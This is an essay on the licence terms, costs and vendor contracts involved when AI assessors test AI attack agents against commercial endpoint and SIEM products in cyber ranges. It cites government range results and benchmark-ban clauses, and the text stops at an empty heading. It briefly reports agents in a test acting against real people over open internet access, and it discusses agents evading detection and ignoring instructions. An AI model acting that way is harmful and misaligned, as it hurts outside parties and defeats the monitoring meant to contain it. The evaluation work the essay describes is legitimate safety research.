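# Testing AI Attackers Against Commercial Security Products: Licence Terms, Costs and Vendor Agreements

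## AI intrusion tests, security products and the contracts that come with them

An AI intrusion test measures how far an AI system gets when told to break into a computer network. Governments and AI developers run these tests to find out what a new model could do for an attacker, preferably before its public release. The test happens in a cyber range, an isolated network of machines built for attack and defence exercises and usually reset to the same starting state before each run. The body that runs the test, called the AI assessor, may be a government institute, a developer's own test team or a contractor.

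Real company networks contain security software, and assessors increasingly want the same software in their ranges. Under the contracts for this software, many vendors forbid customers to benchmark the product or publish the results, limit what customers may use it for, and charge by the device or by the volume of logs. An assessor that overlooks these terms can run a sound experiment and then have no right to publish the results.

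### How an AI agent goes through a range

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out its commands. The assessor gives the agent a goal, such as taking control of a particular server. The model proposes a command, the program runs it on a machine inside the range and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. This loop can run for many hours without human help, until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure a model's work.

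Models behave inconsistently, so a single run is weak evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, ran seven models a total of 122 times for one comparison of two cyber ranges in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The agents worked inside virtual machines, simulated computers that run as software on a larger one, which kept them apart from the institute's other systems. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI builds whole ranges from virtual machines because containers, the lighter alternative used for most hacking puzzles, make it hard to include Windows machines or realistic network monitoring. The choice also matters for licensing, because most commercial security products are designed to run on a full operating system.

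AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines in 4 segments. The attack exploits a chain of planted weaknesses in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that limit.

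AISI concluded from this only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given network access. The institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the range had no defenders or defensive software and did not penalise an agent for setting off alarms.

These figures were soon out of date. In May 2026 a later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). By July the best American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, and the two most reliable finished 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Those results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An average that close to the maximum leaves little room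 to measure further improvement. In April, AISI had predicted that ranges without defences would stop separating the strongest models, and said it would add endpoint detection, active monitoring and live incident response.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. With the models' cyber safeguards switched off, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the goal every time a run finished, but none of the older GPT-5.6 Sol's runs succeeded (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five hours in Constantin's headline are not typical.

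That median comes from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), which also lists the network's defences. These were single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated endpoint protection. The network had no security operations centre, the team that watches alerts in a large organisation, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly inside nested virtual machines. A fault in the range's router also gave the agents a better starting position than the designers intended. The December result goes well beyond the April one because it shows that these models can take over a hardened network with endpoint protection running and nobody watching. The test did not cover a network where somebody reads the alerts.

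### What the security products do, and what a range lacks without them

An endpoint product, often called endpoint detection and response (EDR), is software on each computer that records activity, raises alerts and can block attacks. The activity it records includes programs starting, files changing and connections opening. The customer can usually choose whether it only raises alerts or also blocks. In a range, the assessor can turn blocking on to test whether the agent gets through, or turn it off so that the agent can continue to the end and the assessor can see how much of its activity was detectable. Most commercial products send their records, known as telemetry, to the vendor's cloud, where much of the analysis takes place.

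A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from many machines and searches them together, so it can detect suspicious combinations, such as a failed login on one computer and an odd connection on another. Elastic's *A game of nations* describes a SIEM used in the military exercise Locked Shields. The SIEM collected operating system events, records of the Windows command shell, firewall and intrusion detection logs, threat intelligence, and all the data from the endpoint product. Elastic, which sells both kinds of product, had set the endpoint software to blocking mode.

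Commercial security products can evidently be used in cyber ranges. Palmer and Chen, writing for Elastic, installed a single program on every virtual machine in a laboratory range to both collect data and protect the machine. Garside, also on Elastic's site, describes teams using the company's software in a 2026 military exercise with over 2,500 people from 29 countries. Vendors have good reason to like such events because their products help defenders train. They have less reason to welcome a published finding that an AI attacker got past their product, and most of the contractual problems arise over such findings.

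A range that aims to imitate a well-run company needs a SIEM and something that responds to alerts, as well as an endpoint product. In a 2024 exercise, a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, took over an organisation's network with permission. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the organisation had relied too heavily on endpoint products and had too little protection at the network level. It also found traces of the team's early activity but failed to act on them promptly.

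An assessor who tests without security products mainly loses the ability to see how noisy an agent is. In an undefended range, an agent that tries ten thousand passwords scores the same as one that moves quietly, though a real company might catch the first within an hour. Ghanem said he would probably first want to check whether an agent can avoid a monitoring system. He added that defenders can study the records of a run to learn what an AI attacker looks like on a network.

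Free and open-source monitoring tools can supply part of what a test needs, and their licences tend to be far more permissive than those of commercial products. An assessor with little money or time may reasonably start with them. However, a result against a home-made detector provides little evidence about the products that banks and hospitals run, which are the ones that matter for the policy question.

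Cloud products also conflict with the isolation of the range. In July 2026 agents in an AISI test used open internet access to act against real people and organisations, and the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By the time it resumed most of its work, it had tightened controls on internet access and begun to monitor runs live, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An endpoint product that reports to its vendor needs an outbound connection from the range, so the assessor must either allow a narrow connection to the vendor's servers or choose software that runs entirely on the assessor's own machines. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which AISI called unusual for an organisation today, according to Zorz.

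### How the contract comes about

Vendors usually license security software to customers rather than selling it outright. A licence lets the customer use the product on conditions set out in the vendor's standard terms, a published contract that binds both sides without negotiation unless they sign something else.

Clicking a button is often enough to accept a vendor's terms, which appear in full or as a link when someone installs the product or opens the vendor's web console. American courts generally enforce such agreements if the user could see the terms and did something to agree. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held a buyer to a licence that he could read only after paying, because the program displayed it and he could have returned the product. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), another appeals court refused to bind people who had downloaded free software from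 a page where the terms were out of sight below the download button. English courts similarly ask whether the vendor gave reasonable notice of the terms before the contract was made.

Click-through licences cause particular trouble in a range because engineers automate acceptance. A script that rebuilds twenty machines before every run may accept the licence each time. The organisation has then probably agreed to the terms, quite possibly without anyone authorised to sign contracts having read them. Arguing that the engineer lacked authority is a weak defence, because a vendor can usually assume that the person who sets up software for an employer may accept its licence. Vendors also revise their terms, so an assessor should keep a dated copy of the version it accepted.

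Larger purchases go through an order form, a page or two listing the products, quantities, dates and price. The form also brings in the standard terms, sometimes only by a web link. Under English law, a signature normally binds the signer to a contract's terms even if they haven't read them, a rule that lawyers trace to *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). The order form is also the natural place to change the terms, because a special condition there usually prevails over the standard text. An email from a salesperson usually does not change them, since most standard terms include a clause making the written contract the whole agreement.

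Many vendors sell through resellers, and public bodies often buy that way. The assessor then tends to have one contract with the reseller about price and delivery and another with the vendor about use, which the assessor may accept with a click at installation. A reseller can offer a discount but normally cannot waive the vendor's terms, so its assurance that testing is allowed does not mean the vendor permits it.

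A range that needs a product for three weeks could use a free trial, but the trial is also a contract, often with stricter terms than the paid version. Vendors offer trials to help prospective customers decide whether to buy, so an assessor that never meant to buy may fall outside that purpose. An institute that already runs a product on its staff laptops and copies it into the range has a similar problem, because the existing contract still applies.

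### The parties and what they need to settle

Whoever accepts the terms is the vendor's customer, and in an AI test that may not be the assessor. SpecterOps, the US security company that helped build Zero Energy, sells fully managed ranges for AI evaluation and will run many copies at once, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. If such a contractor installs the endpoint product under its own licence, a ban on publishing may not bind the assessor directly, since a contract generally binds only the parties to it. I would not rely on that, because the contractor may have promised the vendor to keep third parties away from the product or to pass every restriction on to them, and it will then want the same promise from the assessor.

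The AI developer supplies the model, sometimes before release, and expects to see how it performed. Its staff will read transcripts, which record all of an agent's commands and their output and may include the security product's alerts and messages. If the vendor treats those alerts and messages as confidential, the assessor can breach the licence by sharing the transcripts. The vendor also receives telemetry that records how the model attacks, which the developer may want to keep secret if the model is unreleased.

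Some companies hold more than one of these roles. Microsoft sells an endpoint product and a SIEM, and on 5 May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with it on high-risk capability evaluation. Google develops frontier models and sells a SIEM. Such a partnership may make permission easier to get, but it also gives readers a reason to ask how the assessor chose the product and who saw the results first.

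The contract between these parties has to settle whether the assessor may test, whether it may publish, who gets the data and what the work costs. A licence to run a product does not automatically permit attacks on it, and terms that allow use only to protect the customer's own business may not cover tests on a fictional company's network. Publication needs separate permission, because a vendor can allow private tests and still forbid disclosure, which would let an institute brief ministers but not the public.

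Whether the vendor may use test data affects the validity of the results as well as confidentiality. If it may use telemetry from the first ten runs to improve its detection, the eleventh run could be against a different version of the product, and the assessor can no longer treat the runs as repeats of one experiment.

The model itself is often cheap to run. In July 2026 a 100-million-token run on a range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). At those prices an assessor will want dozens of runs, many of them in parallel. Each parallel copy of a 20-machine range can add 20 devices to the endpoint licence and raise the SIEM bill by producing more logs.

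## Clauses that forbid benchmarking or publishing results

A publication ban is a clause that forbids disclosing test results or performance data without the vendor's consent. It is also called a DeWitt clause, after a database researcher whose results angered Oracle in the early 1980s.

### From a database test to a standard clause

In 1981 David DeWitt and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin were finishing an experimental database machine called DIRECT and wanted to measure its speed. According to DeWitt's *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, no standard test for databases existed, so they wrote one. *Benchmarking Database Systems* (Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill, 1983) then compared DIRECT with four other systems, including Oracle. The researchers timed queries with one user at a time on artificial tables of up to 10,000 rows. Generating the data themselves let them control how many rows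 each query returned.

They also named the products. Oracle's results were unusually poor, according to the essay *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking*. In an interview for Dyck (2002), *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, DeWitt recalled that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had phoned the head of his department and demanded that the university fire him, which it did not do. In his own account, DeWitt had written only that the chief executive of one company complained repeatedly to the department's chairman. The story that Ellison also stopped Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates is hearsay.

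Oracle then added to its licence a ban on publishing benchmarks. Miller and Heymann date the change to 1983 in *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*. DeWitt told Dyck that everybody else soon added the clause too, although IBM still had not in 2002.

Wheeler (2017), in *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal*, attributes the clause's spread to competition. Once one vendor has the clause, nobody can publish rigorous criticism of its product, while rivals without one can still be criticised, so they feel pressure to adopt it. Moran (2003), in *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*, quoted the licence for Microsoft's SQL Server database, which required customers to get "prior written approval" before showing benchmark results to any third party. Microsoft still uses almost the same wording in the licence for its Defender security application.

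### What current contracts forbid

Endpoint vendors tend to have the strictest terms. CrowdStrike publishes one set of terms for all its products. SentinelOne's *Solutions Addendum* contains the licence restrictions for its endpoint platform, and a separate master agreement covers everything else. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) covers its hardware, software and cloud subscriptions.

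The SIEM vendor Splunk has loosened its rule. Its old, undated *Software License Agreement* banned disclosure of any evaluation of its paid or free software. By February 2025, its General Terms had a restriction aimed at competitors. Splunk (2026) issued a new edition in May, and section 1.2, which matters to anyone signing now, may differ from the 2025 wording shown here. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, permits benchmarks under certain conditions (AWS, 2026).

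| Contract | Version | Clause | Rule for the customer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, Terms and Conditions | Online text, no date at its head | 3.3(ix) | No competitive benchmarking and no publishing of performance data. May compare products for internal use | Outright ban |
| SentinelOne, Singularity Platform Terms | 14 May 2026 | 3(xi) | No disclosing or publishing of any performance information or analysis | Outright ban |
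| Palo Alto Networks, End User License Agreement | February 2025 | 2c(vi) | No disclosing of benchmark, performance or comparison tests, including a contractor's | Outright ban |
| Splunk, old Software License Agreement | Undated | Restrictions, item (vi) for paid software, (vii) for free | No disclosing of benchmark tests or any other evaluation | Outright ban |
| Microsoft, Defender application licence | Undated | 5(d) | May disclose benchmark results only with prior written approval | Consent needed |
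| Splunk, General Terms | 14 February 2025 | 1.2(v) | No testing of performance or functionality "for competitive purposes" | Competitors only |
| Microsoft, Defender application licence | Undated | 1(e) | Direct competitors may benchmark only if they waive stricter limits in their own terms | Reciprocal waiver |
| AWS, Service Terms | 11 May 2026 | 1.8 | May benchmark and publish with everything needed to replicate the test, and must let AWS do the same to the customer's products | Publish if replicable, plus reciprocal waiver |

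The wording of the outright bans affects who may hear a result. CrowdStrike forbids customers to "publish" performance data, while SentinelOne also forbids disclosure to any third party, and Palo Alto Networks' ban also uses the word "disclose". An institute that privately briefs another public body may well be disclosing results, though arguably not publishing them. Hiring someone else to run the test doesn't avoid the bans. Palo Alto Networks extends its ban to tests by the customer's contractors, and CrowdStrike and SentinelOne forbid customers to help or allow a third party to do what the customer may not.

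CrowdStrike's exception for internal comparison suits a bank choosing between two products. It is less useful to an AI assessor that wants to publish its findings, because CrowdStrike defines internal use as use for the customer's own information security purposes.

Microsoft's clause provides for consent, but Microsoft has no deadline for answering and need not give reasons, so an unanswered email has the same effect as a refusal. Microsoft also warns that when someone signs in with a work account, the organisation's own agreement with Microsoft may apply instead of the application licence, so an institute should check that agreement for a benchmarking rule too.

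Splunk's 2025 restriction depends on the purpose of the test. A government institute that sells no software has a good argument that its purpose is not competitive. The argument is much weaker for a frontier developer that also sells a SIEM, as Google does, or for a contractor with its own detection product. Splunk doesn't define a competitive purpose, so an assessor working closely with such a company should ask Splunk to confirm its interpretation in writing.

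Reciprocal waivers are aimed at competitors who want to publish tests of other companies' products while forbidding tests of their own. Olsson and Xin (2021), in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, announced that the data company Databricks had dropped its publication ban and adopted such a waiver. If a rival benchmarks Databricks, or instructs somebody else to, the rival's own ban no longer protects it from a Databricks benchmark. AWS asks every customer that runs a benchmark for the waiver. An institute with no products gives up nothing by agreeing, but an AI developer would let AWS benchmark its models and publish the results even if the developer's own terms forbid it.

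AWS's other condition is hard for AI tests to meet. Any disclosure must include all the information needed to replicate the test, and the customer must also give that information to AWS. For a database speed test that means the queries and hardware settings, but for an AI attacker it could mean the prompts, the program that connects the model to the range, the network layout and perhaps the route the agent took. Few assessors would want to publish all of that, and nobody outside the developer could replicate a test of an unreleased model. An assessor in this position would need a special agreement even with a vendor that allows benchmarking.

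Open source licences don't contain publication bans, as Wheeler notes. But a company may sell support or a hosted version of an open source tool under a separate contract, so the code's licence does not settle the matter for a paying customer. Anyone considering Google's SIEM should look for the rule on benchmarks in the current version of Google Cloud's *Términos Específicos del Servicio* (Service Specific Terms), which cover both its SecOps security products and its ordinary cloud services.

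Whether a restriction applies can depend on the edition of the terms. SentinelOne lists revisions of its platform terms on 14 dates between February 2022 and May 2026. Its master agreement lets it amend that agreement at its sole discretion, and customers accept the change by continuing to use the product. Splunk promises that its updates will not add restrictions during a customer's current term. However, the old Splunk licence stays in force perpetually for purchased software, so an institute that uses an old installation in its range may still be bound by the old ban.

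### Whether an assessor may print one sentence

Suppose a government institute that assesses AI and sells nothing has accepted a security product's standard terms without changes. It has run an AI agent against the product and wants to report, by name, that the product alerted on 12 of 40 runs.

Rewriting the sentence as a finding about the AI would not help. If the product alerted on 12 of 40 runs, the agent went unnoticed in the other 28, so "the agent avoided detection in 70% of runs" discloses the same fact. The same number measures both the attacker and the product, which is why a clause written to stop database comparisons restricts so much AI safety testing.

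CrowdStrike's terms forbid publishing an alert rate, because it is performance data. An institute could include the rate in an internal memo comparing two products for its own security.

SentinelOne's terms are broader. They bar the institute from publishing "performance information or analysis", which on any natural reading includes an alert count, and from sharing it privately with third parties, including the company that built the model.

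The sentence also breaches Palo Alto Networks' terms, no matter who did the 40 runs. A lawyer might argue that the clause covers "tests" and that one number is not a test. I would give that argument little weight, since the number is only the result of a performance test.

Under Microsoft's application licence, the institute may print the sentence only with Microsoft's prior written approval, because forty repeated runs with a counted outcome are very likely a benchmark test. If the institute's own agreement with Microsoft replaces that licence, the terms of that agreement apply instead.

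The 2025 Splunk terms probably allow the institute to publish an alert count, with "the SIEM" in place of "the product". The institute's purpose isn't competitive, and Splunk agrees that customers own the reporting results they derive from their own data. Splunk keeps ownership of its own materials, including the text of its detection rules, so the institute could say that a search matched on 12 runs but should not print a Splunk-supplied search in an appendix. Under the old Splunk licence it could print neither, since an alert count is clearly an "other evaluation".

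AWS lets the institute publish the sentence about a released service if it also publishes enough information to replicate the 40 runs and gives AWS the same information. As written, the duty to inform AWS also applies to benchmarks the customer never publishes.

Testers often work around these clauses by leaving out the product's name. Olsson and Xin mention research papers that compare anonymous systems labelled "DBMS-X", and Wheeler describes a 2018 report by the US standards agency NIST that listed the tools it tested but labelled their results "Tool A", "Tool B" and so on. Strictly, this does not comply with the outright bans. SentinelOne's clause covers performance information "relating to" its platform, which includes results that don't name it. Anonymity makes a complaint less likely, but it fails when the product is easy to guess, for example because the institute has announced a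 partnership with one vendor.

An assessor can reduce the problem by setting the product to raise alerts without blocking. In blocking mode, the agent's success rate partly measures the product, so the ban may cover the main result. With alerts only, the assessor can publish how many steps the model completed and what the run cost, and withhold the alert counts until it has permission. The test then won't show whether the product would have stopped the agent, so this approach is better for an assessor that has already failed to get consent than for one that hasn't asked yet.

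Breaching the standard terms can also be expensive. Palo Alto Networks limits each side's liability to one million dollars or the amount paid for the product, whichever is greater, but the limit does not apply when a customer breaks the use restrictions, which include the publication ban. Splunk likewise removes its cap for breaches of section 1.2, and its customers agree in advance that such a breach would likely cause irreparable harm. Splunk includes this clause because American courts generally look for irreparable harm before ordering someone to stop doing something, such as keeping a paper online. Whether a court would enforce a publication ban against a public-interest tester is much less certain than the terms suggest.

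### Confidentiality as a second ban

An assessor may be unable to publish its results even if the vendor agrees to delete the publication ban. Most of these contracts also contain a confidentiality clause, under which each side promises to keep the other's non-public information secret. Whether that clause covers test results depends mainly on how the contract defines confidential information.

SentinelOne's definition of confidential information is the most likely to cover an alert count, because it includes information about the company's products "gained by Customer through use of the Solutions". The institute could reply that the definition opens with information that one party discloses to the other, and that SentinelOne never disclosed the count because the institute produced it. I think this argument is reasonable, but the master agreement lists examples like this one in order to include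 them, and an institute would be unwise to rely on the argument when deciding to publish.

The confidentiality duty lasts for the term of the agreement and three years afterwards. If the institute ran its test in January 2027, and its subscription and the agreement both ended that December, it could not publish the sentence until December 2030, when the AI model would be long obsolete. Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets.

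CrowdStrike's definition of confidential information covers non-public information that the customer should reasonably know to be confidential, however the customer obtained it. It excludes information that the customer developed independently without using CrowdStrike's confidential information. A bare count seems to fall outside the definition, though CrowdStrike could argue that the institute derived the count from confidential alerts.

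The contract more clearly forbids publishing alerts. CrowdStrike counts the detections its software generates as "CrowdStrike Data", which it treats as part of the product, and customers may not publicly display any portion of the product. Publishing a screenshot of an alert would breach that rule even if the contract had no ban on performance data. Customers also may not let a CrowdStrike competitor view the product, so an assessor could breach the contract without publishing anything if it sends transcripts containing CrowdStrike alerts to a model developer with its own security business, such as Microsoft or Google.

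Splunk's confidentiality clause is much less of an obstacle. The 2026 terms define confidential information as non-public information that one party discloses to the other, and a count that the institute derives from its own logs doesn't come from Splunk. Microsoft's application licence has no confidentiality clause, although an institute's wider agreement with Microsoft may have one. AWS imposes strict secrecy on beta and preview services. It owns the customer's test observations about them and treats even their existence as confidential. An assessor that chooses a newly announced detection service should check whether AWS has released it generally, because until then the secrecy terms make the permission to benchmark of little use.

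CrowdStrike's confidentiality terms also require customers to report an unauthorised disclosure within 72 hours of learning of it, so an institute that finds a confidential alert in a published appendix cannot just replace the file. Splunk allows disclosure that law enforcement agencies or regulators compel, but this does not cover a citizen's freedom-of-information request. A public body that must answer such requests needs an exception that covers them. Any permission to publish should state that it overrides both the publication ban and the confidentiality clause.

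### The vendors' reasons

Vendors mainly argue that bad tests produce misleading numbers. Moran quotes a reader from the vendor community who wrote that the clause stops people spreading poor results caused by accidental or deliberate misconfiguration. If a tester needs the vendor's agreement, the vendor can check the set-up first. Moran adds that changing one setting can dramatically change the results of a database benchmark, and that tuning mistakes are easy to make.

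The argument has some force even in the case that led to these clauses. Bitton and colleagues wanted to give Oracle about a megabyte of memory for holding data, but the system wouldn't run reliably with that much, so they cut it to about 50 kilobytes. Oracle could fairly have complained that this put it at a disadvantage. But they disclosed the problem and tried to find out whether it mattered by running the commercial version of INGRES, another of the systems, with 20 memory buffers and then with 400. They found virtually no difference. As they admitted, this doesn't prove that Oracle would have behaved the same way, but readers could judge the result for themselves. DeWitt also warned at the front of the paper that the numbers described the products at one moment and that new releases would perform differently.

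AI cyber ranges make misconfiguration more likely. An endpoint product may run with its default policy, lose its connection to the vendor's cloud because the range is isolated, or behave oddly inside nested virtual machines. AISI had to switch off a group of Windows protections in Zero Energy for that last reason. A vendor whose product raised 12 alerts in 40 runs under such conditions could fairly object if the headline blamed the product. It could also point out that 40 runs is a small sample. If the runs are independent, an observed rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 18% to 45%.

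These are good reasons for the vendor to check the configuration before the test and see the results before publication, but they don't justify a veto, which also suppresses well-run tests with large samples. AWS addresses the same concern by requiring testers to publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and giving vendors a right of reply would address most of the remaining concerns.

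Vendors also worry about rivals. Moran says a group with an agenda could make a subtle mistake on purpose to favour one database, which is a reasonable worry because companies do use benchmarks as advertising. Databricks, for example, had just set an official record on a standard database test when it called on the industry to drop publication bans, so it had something to gain from more benchmarking. But an outright ban also applies to public institutes, which don't have a rival's motive to cheat. Splunk's 2025 terms show that a vendor can restrict tests made for competitive purposes without stopping everyone else from publishing.

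Publishing a weakness in security software could also help attackers, a concern that hardly arises with database speed. A criminal learns little from a bare alert rate, since every product misses some attacks. A detailed account of which actions went unnoticed would be far more useful to an attacker, but a responsible assessor would withhold it or give the vendor time to fix the problem, whatever the licence said. Criminals can also obtain a copy of the product and test it themselves, ignoring the contract, so the ban mostly restrains people who would have handled the information carefully.

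I think this reason is strongest for comparisons between named products, because an attacker could use a ranking to decide whose customers to attack first. Even there, the customers of the worst product have the most to gain from seeing the ranking.

### The critics' case

Critics argue that buyers cannot choose security tools sensibly if nobody may publish how well they work. Miller and Heymann, computer scientists at DeWitt's old university, made this argument to NIST in response to a May 2021 US executive order on cybersecurity, which called for software developers to use tools that search code for flaws. They pointed out that the licences for such tools often forbid users to share what the tools find, so buyers have to rely on what the vendors tell them. They quoted clauses from three commercial products. One banned publishing any benchmark, another banned disclosing the tool's output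 without approval, and the third banned any comparison with other products.

Miller and Heymann's best evidence is a study that Miller published with James Kupsch in 2009, when the licences of two leading tools, Fortify and Coverity, still allowed it. The tools found only a small percentage of the serious vulnerabilities that a skilled analyst had found by hand, and reported thousands of flaws that turned out to have no security implications. Miller and Heymann say both licences now prohibit publishing such results. Years later, one company's legal department demanded that the university rescind the paper, but the university's lawyers successfully resisted. The study covered only two products, so its results can't be generalised to the whole market, but they are the kind of information that these clauses keep from buyers.

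DeWitt offers some evidence that publishing benchmark results improves products. He thinks his benchmark became popular mainly because it named real products. Vendors fought what he calls "benchmark wars", releasing new numbers with each version, and the large performance differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. He and his colleagues later built two multiuser benchmarks but deliberately avoided comparing products, and vendors ignored both. He concluded that being "gun shy" had been a mistake. DeWitt is judging his own work, and competition would surely have improved databases anyway, but his explanation of why the later benchmarks failed is plausible, and he is criticising his own earlier choice.

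The same history gives a reason to be cautious about benchmarks. DeWitt complains that vendors later concentrated on a rival test that reduced each system to one number and left important components untested. Moran similarly says that buyers can learn little about one workload from a result on another. If security vendors competed over a number like "12 of 40", they might tune their products to the published range, and the next assessor would learn less about how the products handle a new attacker. An assessor can limit this by changing its ranges and keeping some of them private. The risk is a reason to publish carefully, but I don't think it justifies a ban.

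Wheeler argues more broadly that the bans distort the market as well as hide information. A vendor with a ban can pay for a flattering comparison with products that have no ban, and nobody may publish a test of the vendor's own product to refute it. Open source tools suffer most because anyone may criticise them. Likewise, if an institute testing AI attackers can publish results only against open source detectors, readers may conclude that commercial products are safer, even though the institute's unpublished results may show the opposite.

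The claim that unbiased benchmarks of many products are nearly impossible to get is too strong. Security vendors take part in some public tests, and a vendor can always agree to waive its ban. But vendors then choose which tests to join, so readers should treat a product's absence as missing information, not as a sign that it would have done well.

Wheeler wants legislators to ban the clauses. His model is the US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which bars businesses from using form contracts to suppress customers' reviews. He guesses that the act does not cover most publication bans in software licences, and Gregory Klass and Eric Burger of Georgetown University, in a 2016 report he cites, read it as covering only consumer contracts. The act would not help a government institute that licenses an endpoint product.

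## Clauses that limit the test itself and give the vendor its data

An assessor can breach its licence by running a test, even if it publishes nothing. Vendors also restrict what customers may use a product for, what they may do to it and who may run it, and a test with an AI attacker comes close to breaching most of these restrictions. During the test, the product sends data about the attack to the vendor, which usually has broad rights to use that data.

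### Internal use

Vendors license these products for the customer's internal use, but define internal use differently. CrowdStrike's definition is the narrowest. It limits customers to protecting their own information security, and excludes use for anyone else's benefit or for developing any product or service, even if only the customer benefits.

An institute that sends an AI agent through an invented company's network isn't protecting its own computers. A bank testing its own defences has a much stronger argument that such testing teaches it to defend itself than a body that tests models to advise ministers. An AI developer's test team has the same problem, and if it uses the transcripts to train its model to refuse such attacks, CrowdStrike could also reasonably call that developing a product.

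SentinelOne's terms are somewhat looser. They allow use in support of the customer's internal business, security and operations, which should cover an AI institute whose business is testing AI models. But they forbid customers to offer any part of the platform as a benefit or service to third parties, which could be a problem for a company that sells AI tests and includes the endpoint product in its test range.

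Palo Alto Networks lets customers use its software for any internal purpose, but its cloud subscriptions only to secure their own infrastructure. Most endpoint products rely on the vendor's cloud, so the stricter rule will often apply. The company also sells laboratory licences, which customers may not use on live systems. These suit a test range better, but all the other restrictions still apply.

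Splunk's 2025 terms allow customers to analyse data from their own systems, networks and devices, and forbid them to monitor anyone else's. A range on the institute's own servers fits these terms fairly well, because the invented company does not exist apart from the institute, but a range on a contractor's servers fits them badly. Splunk also offers "Test and Development" licences for non-production systems, which customers may use to try out new kinds of data. An institute signing now should read the 2026 edition of the general terms and the product-specific terms, which Splunk updated in August 2026.

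Buying through a government framework does not necessarily remove these limits. One British public-sector order on Contracts Finder, the government's website for public contracts, includes CrowdStrike's standard terms as an annex. The order refers the buyer to section 7 of an exhibit to those terms for its obligations, but CrowdStrike's online version puts them in section 5. The annex is probably a different edition, so a buyer in this position should read the annex rather than the online version.

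### Testing the product, attacking it and writing attack code

Section 3(vi) of SentinelOne's platform terms forbids customers to test the platform's "efficacy or vulnerability", except for legitimate testing in coordination with SentinelOne by a customer that is considering a subscription. An institute that coordinates fully with SentinelOne but has no plan to buy still breaches this clause. An institute that already subscribes may also breach it, unless it can say that it is considering a renewal. Counting alerts over 40 runs is a test of efficacy even if the institute never shares the count.

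If nobody records what the product detects, the assessor could fairly reply that it is testing the model and that the product is only part of the test environment. But the main reason to install the product is to record what it detects.

SentinelOne does allow customers evaluating its platform to install a kit of malware samples that it supplies. They must do so under SentinelOne's direction, in a controlled environment that has no link to a live network and can reach only SentinelOne's management server. This is close to a cyber range with one narrow outbound connection. An assessor asking for permission can therefore point out that SentinelOne already accepts this set-up, and that the only new element is an attacker that chooses its own actions.

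CrowdStrike does not ban efficacy tests in general, but it forbids "any stress tests, competitive benchmarking or analysis" apart from comparisons for internal use, and defines none of these terms. A stress test normally means overloading a system, so a single agent on 20 machines hardly counts, though attacking dozens of ranges in parallel might look like one in the vendor's cloud. The ban on "analysis" is more worrying because almost any study of the product would breach it, unless "competitive" also applies to that word, in which case a government institute has little to fear.

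Palo Alto Networks restricts only disclosure, so it allows private tests that count as internal use. Splunk forbids competitive tests and tests meant to uncover the algorithms inside its products. An institute may therefore record which searches matched, but should not try to reconstruct how Splunk's own detection models work.

The endpoint vendors also forbid attacks on the product itself. CrowdStrike's customers may not circumvent the product's functions or attempt to gain unauthorised access to it. SentinelOne bans any action "in an effort to circumvent or undermine" its platform, and Palo Alto Networks bans interference with its subscriptions. Splunk's closest equivalent clause protects only licence keys and similar controls on copying and use.

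An endpoint product's main function is to detect attackers, so an agent that goes unnoticed has arguably circumvented it. A court might well read circumvention more narrowly, as tampering with the product. Otherwise a company that hired people to attack its own network would breach its licence whenever they went undetected.

The assessor also gains little by arguing that an AI agent did the tampering. An AI agent can't be a party to a contract, and the assessor chose its goal and let it run, so a court would very probably treat the agent's actions as the assessor's own. Telling the agent to leave the security product alone would help to show that the assessor did not try to circumvent anything. But the agent may ignore the instruction, and the test would be less realistic because a real attacker would not give it.

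Rules on malicious code pose less risk to these tests than their wording suggests. CrowdStrike forbids customers to use its product to develop malware or to steal or destroy data. The agent may write malicious code during a run, but it does not normally use CrowdStrike's product to do so. This argument is weaker if the agent can read the product's alerts, so there is a contractual reason to hide them from it. SentinelOne forbids customers to use its platform to store, transmit or test for viruses. Taken literally, this bans what customers buy the product to do, so a court would probably read it narrowly. The clause could still cause a dispute if the product uploads copies of the agent's code.

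### Contractors and trials

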